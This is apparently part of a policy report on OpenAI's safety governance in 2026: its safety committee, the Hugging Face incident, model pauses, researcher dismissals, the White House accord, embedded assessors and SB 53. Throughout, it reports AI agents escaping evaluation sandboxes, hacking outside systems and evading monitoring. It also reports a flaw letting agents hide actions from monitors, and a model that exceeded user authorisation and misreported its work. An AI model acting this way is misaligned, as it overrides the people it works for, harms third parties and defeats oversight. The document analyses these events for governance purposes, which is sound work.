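- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had also reported to the police. OpenAI realized only afterwards that its own models were responsible, about a week after the attack.
- On July 21, OpenAI said so publicly.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, had not been running on these evaluations. It admitted that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

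Critics said OpenAI could have seen the risk without hindsight. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI's disclosures strongly suggested the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and cited an employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry on September 9, called the decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

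OpenAI's defense is reasonable for May, when staff saw strange messages they could not interpret, but much weaker for July 7. By then the company knew that models had got out onto the internet, had connected suspicious activity to this evaluation, and had just repaired a server that the agents had brought down. OpenAI has not said publicly who decided to start again after three days.

### Could the committee have stopped the tests?

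There is no public evidence that the committee knew about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, which is the only role the company has described for it.

According to OpenAI, an internal research model that it did not intend to release did most of the hacking. No launch review would have brought that model before the committee. If the directors had relied on launch reviews to learn about new models, they could have done everything expected of them and still not known about the company's most dangerous model.

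The committee's mandate probably allowed it to object to resuming the tests on July 7. But it would have had to hear about the crash within three days, and the people best placed to report it belonged to an organization whose responders had already advised that the evaluation could continue. Kolter had the right to see what the PBC's directors see, but that would have alerted him only if the directors had been alerted themselves.

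In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, a commentary published while details were still emerging, Branch (2026) called the attack a governance failure and listed the choices behind it, including the choice to run the models without safeguards, which "presumably landed on Altman's desk". That may be true of the general design of the tests. It is less likely to be true of the advice of June 27, which reads like a routine judgment by technical staff. If the problem never went beyond those staff, a broader veto for the committee would have changed nothing, but requiring that any sandbox escape be reported to Kolter within a day might have made a difference.

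Not For Private Gain raised another decision that OpenAI would have made long before a launch. It cited reports that OpenAI's next model, Astra, uses a technique that makes it more capable and cheaper to run but makes its reasoning harder to monitor. If the reports are accurate, a committee that first considers the technique at the final review is poorly placed to object, because OpenAI has already paid for the training and a director who opposes the technique has to reject the whole model.

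The coalition also graded OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, citing the Hugging Face attack as one reason. This grade goes further than the evidence, because the rule binds directors, and nobody has shown that directors made the decisions of June and July or that anyone who did weighed shareholders' interests. Staff can restart a dangerous test because they are overconfident or tired, without considering money.

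### Who held back OpenAI's models

OpenAI held back its strongest models several times over the next two months, and each time the company or its executives gave the public explanation.

On August 7, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that after internal tests OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires the company to stop development at that level until it has suitable safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the framework and said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

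Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was introducing stricter security. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed on hold until the company could move them to better-protected systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the new controls would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI said that it had "incurred great cost" and that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

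On September 1 OpenAI classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity and said that it would release the model soon. Astra's safeguards included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's files. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model became critical, because the framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level, but it had not done so. The framework also predated the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards regardless of the thresholds. A discretionary veto is most useful when, as here, the written rules do not cover the situation. It is not known whether the committee reviewed the safeguards, approved them or asked for more.

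Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that a November 30 essay, credited to Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, cited the pause as an example of a safety decision that put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The essay argued for shared standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind.

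On September 28 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorized or describe its work to them properly. It was also less "lazy" than earlier models, in that it kept going when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities. A business customer would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and reports its work poorly. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back, so the case provides little evidence of what would happen if the two conflicted.

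OpenAI deserves some credit for these decisions, since the pauses were expensive and at least one product did not ship when planned. The pauses show that someone at OpenAI can stop work on a leading model. The public statements suggest that management made the decisions, and crediting the committee would be a guess.

The committee's absence from the announcements is only weak evidence that it did nothing. OpenAI did not announce the committee's two formal delays either, and they became known only because Musk sued and a lawyer questioned Kolter in court. Executives may have consulted the committee in August, or held a model back because they expected the committee to refuse. A veto can have that effect without being used, but a company might also hold a model back because it fears another Hugging Face. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing when the committee reviewed each model and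 what it decided.

### A part-time committee with borrowed staff

Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Lopatto and Field reported that he described separate teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, the rules for model behavior, and investigations. When disbanded safety teams came up, he said other teams had taken over some of the research. These people could give the committee a lot of information, but they work for the company whose releases it reviews.

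The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. According to the Daily Journal, Altman said at the trial that the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees because its wealth was in shares it could not readily sell, and it had lacked the means to make grants until very recently.

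That explains the late start on grants, but not the lack of oversight staff. Under clause 13 of the memorandum, the nonprofit could have asked the PBC for engineers on the first day without selling any shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may have given the reason in his testimony. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so his wording is only weak evidence. But if he does see safety as the PBC's job, he is unlikely to press for a second team to check the PBC's work.

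A small staff would make a difference because someone has to decide which problems the directors hear about. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them, including attempts to escape sandboxes and evade monitoring. No committee could read all those reports. The PBC's employees presumably now choose the few that reach the committee, and the staff who judged on June 27 that there was no need to stop the evaluation would have had little reason to choose that incident.

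David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's major launches, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". He objected to its habit of releasing models, finding the problems and then improving the safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. By that standard, a committee that reviews models before launch is one useful layer, but it can't make up for missing protection during training.

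### Three dismissals and a letter

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, one of the two outside groups that examined the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

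OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted the company as saying the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it could also use an accusation of leaking to get rid of a critic. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what information was involved.

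On October 8, after losing their jobs, the three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. The Indian Express reported that they had addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, while KJZZ said it was addressed to OpenAI's safety leadership. OpenAI said in a company statement that it agreed with their recommendations. If the letter did go to the committee, these researchers saw the committee as a body they could appeal to.

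The letter also warned that the dismissals had frightened former colleagues. Such fear would hurt the committee even if OpenAI was right about all three, because directors without their own staff depend on employees willing to bring them bad news. The researchers had also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to distance itself from METR, but this had not happened by mid-November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR among four outside groups starting work inside the company.

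### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board on September 9, 2026, filled the second nonprofit-only seat that the agreements required within a year. In July OpenAI had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, which left that seat empty, and Not For Private Gain complained about the vacancy in its September review. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI on its first year under the agreements, notes that Christiano arrived about six weeks before the deadline and treats the appointment as a publicity move amid the uproar over safety. Christiano and Kolter are now two of the eleven directors on the nonprofit's board.

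The motive matters less than what he can do on the Safety and Security Committee. If its four earlier members have stayed, two of the five now answer only to the nonprofit, which is better than one of four but still a minority. The other three are a technology executive, a retired general and a former Sony executive. Kolter had been the committee's only AI researcher. With a second, it is better able to notice when a test does not support the conclusion drawn from it, and management will find it harder to dismiss objections from two specialists than from one.

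The September pause and the decision to withhold GPT‑6.1 Astra both came within three weeks after his appointment. The timing suggests he may have played a part, but OpenAI had already paused work in August without him, and nobody involved has said that he influenced either decision.

Business ties are a bigger problem for the board as a whole than for the committee. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors who served before Christiano as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Vélez and Vince, for example, run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. The only committee member on the list is Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, another large customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he, Altman and Brockman own shares in Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. D'Angelo has more to lose from a slower OpenAI than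 a safety director should, though he may still judge every model on its merits.

### The watchdogs' verdicts

Lawyers and policy advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI wrote the Not For Private Gain review. They went through the agreements clause by clause and separated what they could confirm from what they presumed. For instance, they presumed that the committee's contractual approval right exists, because OpenAI has said nothing about it since the restructuring. They marked the duty to provide the nonprofit with staff as "potentially noncompliant", which seems justified because the committee has little visible help.

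*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and less careful. Its publishers had written to California's attorney general in May 2026 to complain about the overlapping boards, and they state at the start that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. In their summary, they accuse OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but the closures they describe took place over about two years, starting with the Superalignment team in 2024. They also write that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, but that duty falls on the PBC and covers the nonprofit's needs in general. Their arithmetic on the board is correct, though, and their main complaint about the board does not depend on these errors.

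OpenAI can best answer its critics by pointing to what it has done. It paused training at a cost, withheld one model, appointed a well-known safety researcher and gave outsiders access, and according to Kolter nobody resisted the committee. The watchdogs' narrower criticism, that the committee lacks staff and the public cannot see what it does, could still be true. The broader charge, that OpenAI systematically puts money first in safety decisions, would require evidence from inside the company.

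### A report, an investigation and a share listing

The PBC must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when the Not For Private Gain coalition wrote in September. The coalition asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee had used its authority, how it had learned of the Hugging Face problems, what staff and money it had, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. These are the right questions, but the agreement only requires a report on progress toward the mission. OpenAI could probably meet that requirement by describing medical research, without mentioning the committee.

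California's attorney general is in a better position to get answers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, his office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At the federal level, Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions, and on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. But California can also use its rights under the memorandum. Its lawyers could ask for every message notifying Kolter of a sandbox escape, with the date. If the earliest came after July 16, they would have a strong case for adding a duty to notify him.

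OpenAI may list its shares before such a change. According to Not For Private Gain, its chief financial officer told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. By September, OpenAI had announced no plan for the committee after a listing. Listing might at least make the committee's rights public, because US securities rules generally require a company that lists its shares to file its material contracts. An agreement that lets a nonprofit's committee stop the company's main product would very likely count as material.

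## The White House accord and assessors inside the companies

The agreements with California and Delaware bind only OpenAI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promised to have a board committee oversee safety and to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. OpenAI has since agreed to admit embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to internal material. The assessors cannot stop a release, so their influence depends largely on whether their findings reach someone who can.

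### Six signatures and four layers

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four chief executives among the signatories: Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and Musk signed for xAI. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. This leaves a gap in the accord, because Microsoft distributes OpenAI's models and makes its own deployment decisions.

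The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the accord's four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
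- The company will "empower" an internal team to ensure that the controls work and "that any issues are remediated".
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company remedies the problems they identify.

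None of this expressly lets anyone stop a release. A company could keep its promise to "empower" the team by giving it a budget and access to the company's logs. If the team found a fault and the head of a product wanted to launch anyway, the text would not determine who has the final decision.

The committee has a better claim to a veto. A director could argue that she cannot ensure a fault is fixed unless she can hold the model back until it is. But the accord sets no deadline for the fix, so a company could release a model, repair it days later and still say it had kept its word. That is close to the habit David Robinson criticized when he left OpenAI. The committee's duty also begins only when somebody has identified a problem, so a cautious director could not invoke it if the tests were inconclusive. OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, can require safeguards even when a model is within the company's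 risk thresholds.

The accord is broader than a launch veto in one respect, because its controls apply during training. It would have covered the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### A promise without a penalty

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. It also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

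The signatories and the administration already interpret the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown and describes AI as a race with China. His administration might press a company that never set up a committee, but it is much less likely to complain if an existing committee never delays a release.

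A public promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false statements about its own practices as deception. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the administration's new Super Intelligence Force. But "independent", "empower" and "remediated" are vague enough that a company could do very little and still not have made a false statement.

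Competition law may also shape what the companies do. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that joint meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A board committee that independently delays its own company's model faces less antitrust risk than six companies that agree to delay together. This is a practical reason to place the power to refuse a release inside each company, although the accord does not do this.

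### What the companies had done by December

Officials met the signatories again on December 3 and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls were to follow by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board committees was weaker, since each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by January 31 to review compliance with the accord.

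A company may hire its auditor a month before the committee first meets, so management may pick the outsider whose reports the directors will rely on. Anthropic's policy is stricter for its risk reports because the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer.

Neither the accord nor the White House's December statement, as CNA reported it, names a committee at any of the six companies. What follows is therefore about what each could designate:

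- OpenAI has an obvious candidate in the SSC, though most of its members appear to be directors of the PBC as well. Whether that counts as independent depends on a definition the accord lacks.
- Anthropic has directors elected by an outside trust, which could supply independent members. There is no announced committee or charter by which to judge their power over deployment.
- Google and Nvidia also have no announced committee under the accord. They could designate an existing one, such as the audit committee, whose members may know a great deal about accounts and little about AI.
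- Meta is in the same position, with the added difficulty that Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect its directors.
- xAI signed in September, but in December the White House listed SpaceX in its place. The committee would presumably belong to the board of a company that also builds rockets.

So far, nobody outside the companies can check whether the members are independent or whether a charter mentions deployment. OpenAI is a partial exception, because two states had already made it address these issues.

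### From outside testing to work inside the company

OpenAI used outside testers for years before it allowed embedded assessors. Its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how it gave independent groups early versions of models before release, starting with GPT‑4. For GPT‑5, these groups examined abilities such as hacking, deception and working autonomously for long periods. Such testers can learn what a model does when prompted, but not what happened during its training or whether the company's monitoring works.

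In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman responded on September 12 with a similar pledge for OpenAI, promising "employee-like access".

OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them and gave them devices that stayed on the premises. The researchers found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security limits and act with all their users' permissions. An outsider who could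 only send prompts to a model would have struggled to find either.

OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. A committee with the power to halt releases could have required that verification before the next launch, if it had received the findings in time.

### The four assessments of November 2026

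On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies deceptive behavior in AI models, Transluce builds tools for examining models, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the main terms. METR's assessment concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.

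| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope; a second study, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
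| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

One assessor, Apollo, will test whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether hard tests can provoke such behavior, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The question about internal use goes beyond any launch review because it covers models that OpenAI may never release.

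According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo can examine code, datasets, and records of training runs, including the models' available reasoning and the rewards they received. It can also query checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. This access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavorable.

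Goodfire's assignment looks more like consulting, and thezvi compares it to contract work. The work is mainly for the staff who train the models. This could make OpenAI's models safer, since engineers can fix faults they learn about early, but it does little to help a director find out whether the engineers have missed something.

### What the assessors may publish

Under the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

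Apollo has obtained better terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just for being embarrassing. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The rule on conversations is tighter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning, and no document records it, OpenAI can decline to confirm the story. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not what it was. Apollo has described this kind of disclosure as the remedy for disagreements over either rule, and it is unclear whether anyone can hear an appeal.

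OpenAI has some good reasons for such rules. AI companies worry that assessors could take trade secrets to competitors, and an accusation by one employee may be wrong. But OpenAI also had a less admirable reason to be careful about what outsiders publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company around the time of the announcement. Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit may reveal more than the assessors can, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages.

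### The argument over "employee-like access"

Critics focused on the assessors' access to staff messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

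This last rule makes the assessors almost useless as a confidential channel for worried staff. It also came roughly six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they shared with outsiders. An engineer who is not on the approved list would need courage to contact Apollo, knowing the company will hear of it.

Two of the dismissed researchers attacked the terms. Tomek Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was needed, given what Altman had already promised publicly. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their criticism.

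The scope of METR's work is also narrower than it wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehavior, including an analysis of internal incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was "less expansive". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups behind the Not For Private Gain review, considered the scope extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step.

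OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. In the NPR report that Boise State Public Radio carried, the company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet approved and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI presents the program as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

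OpenAI signed with outside evaluators six weeks before the accord's December deadline. It has still fallen short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators have less access than an employee, who can read Slack and talk to a colleague without asking for permission. OpenAI could have defended the narrower access as a trial that protects secrets while both sides learn, but thezvi notes that its announcement did not mention the pledge.

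### Whether better information strengthens a veto

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the SSC has formal authority, and the assessors could give it more real authority. With a finding from METR, SSC members could justify a delay using evidence that did not come from the people who want the release. The finding would also protect a director who refuses to approve the release, because executives would have to explain why they disagree with the outside experts.

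For this to work, the findings have to reach the committee without passing through management first. The accord helps a little, because each company's board committee is supposed to receive reports from outside evaluators. By linking its assessments to the accord, OpenAI has implied that some directors will see the results. It is unclear whether those directors will be the SSC, whether they will get the unredacted text, and whether an assessor may call Kolter directly. If the directors rely on management for the findings, management could reduce a 61-page report to a reassuring summary. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the executives who dismissed the warnings were at the level of management that a report to the board would normally pass through.

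Timing is just as important. Apollo's study lasts four months, and OpenAI could release a model in the middle of it. Requiring the assessors to report serious findings at once, or the committee to wait for them before its final review, would help more than a polished report at the end. Kolter has testified that the committee often held up models just by asking for more data, so it would need no new power to wait for the assessors.

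The assessors also have to examine the right things. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. An assessor with access to incident records and Slack might have seen the early signs of the Hugging Face attack and alerted the SSC before OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, but one confined to a single training run would probably have missed them. METR's proposed study of internal incidents is therefore the assessment most likely to have given the SSC information it could act on.

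Assessors could instead weaken the committee. A director under pressure to approve a launch can cite a clean report from respected outsiders, even if the report covered a different model or a narrow question. The assessors may also want OpenAI to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. This gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But the second assessment is also meant to include information about how test results affect release decisions, and no other part of the program comes as close to showing an outsider whether anyone at OpenAI blocks releases.

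## Laws that make developers write down who decides

A company that breaks the White House accord risks only its reputation and the administration's goodwill, but California can fine one that breaks SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect at the start of 2026. The act requires a developer to publish and follow its own procedure, but does not specify who inside the company may approve or refuse a release.

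### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

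The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. Four of them bear on who decides:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- what internal governance practices it has to make sure that staff carry out these processes
- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

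These laws do not give anyone a veto or require developers to name a responsible person. A framework that left every decision to the chief executive would comply if it described the review that came before each decision.

The act does more to get information to directors. It forbids developers to punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. A warning can therefore reach the board even if the employee's manager doesn't want it to.

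Quarterly updates can reach directors too late, though. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July, so directors might have received a report filed in May only after the attack. The list of protected recipients also leaves out outside evaluators such as METR. An employee dismissed over communication with METR, as Tomek Korbak was by OpenAI, could not rely on this part of the act on the basis of those conversations alone.

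### Rules that companies write for themselves

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The law resembles John Braithwaite's scheme for enforcing rules that companies write themselves, but it doesn't require a state official to approve the framework, or require anyone to tell the state when management overrules its safety staff.

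A company can also change its rules without asking permission. It has 30 days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification, so it could move a decision from a committee to the chief executive and explain the change a month later.

The state cannot easily find out whether a company is keeping its word. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An advocacy brief, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), argued that enforcement would therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right for internal authority in particular, because only insiders know whether a safety panel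 met before a launch, whereas anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could cost it more than that in lost customers and staff.

The bigger problem is that the act rewards companies for making vague commitments. If a developer promises that a particular panel will review every model before staff can use it, one skipped meeting is a violation, whereas almost nothing would violate a promise of "appropriate" governance. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the company to remove the names, deadlines and firm commitments, which would help an insider refuse a release.

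Two provisions work against this. The ten topics are a minimum, so a company can't leave out internal governance. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, including statements in blog posts and voluntary policies as well as the official framework. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company may have sincerely meant a promise that it later abandoned.

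### Other states and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that replaced the ban with duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Even the stronger version did not give the designated staff a right to stop a release.

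Illinois's SB 315 centers on the independent audits that California dropped. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own procedure, which would make it riskier to ignore a safety panel, but an audit gives the panel no new power. In California, SB 813 proposed that state-designated private organizations certify developers' efforts to reduce risk, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill proposed a safety officer or committee with power to stop a release.

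The European Union's rules reach further into a company's structure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its code of practice, which commits them to define who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The code presumes that a company has met this commitment if, among other things, it assigns oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and monitoring to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run the business activities that create the risk.

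The code requires more than disclosure, because a company may have to create a post or separate two jobs to comply. It entitles the monitoring executive to be independent of the product teams, but it does not require those teams to stop when that executive objects.

OpenAI's public account of how it allocates responsibility is much less detailed. OpenAI assigns compliance with the EU code to one subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, and compliance with SB 53 to another, OpenAI OpCo LLC, but doesn't name an executive for either. The public document is only a summary of a fuller one that OpenAI prepares for EU purposes, which may name executives.

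### OpenAI's two frameworks

That public summary is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which also serves as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework, which its announcement of the new document described as still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). California can fine OpenAI for departing from the new framework, while departing from the old one would mainly embarrass the company.

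| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, judges whether models have crossed thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient, then advises leadership | Gives recommendations that inform OpenAI's written reasons for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate"; may propose updates |
| Internal deployment | Covers significant new agents even if only staff use them | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight |
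| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outside testers if it decides that a model warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |
| Most dangerous models | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

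Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. That description is fair for the Safety Advisory Group's role. Under the Preparedness Framework, launching a model without the group's assessment would skip a step that OpenAI had assigned to the group. Under the new framework, OpenAI could argue that a recommendation had not been "available" or "appropriate".

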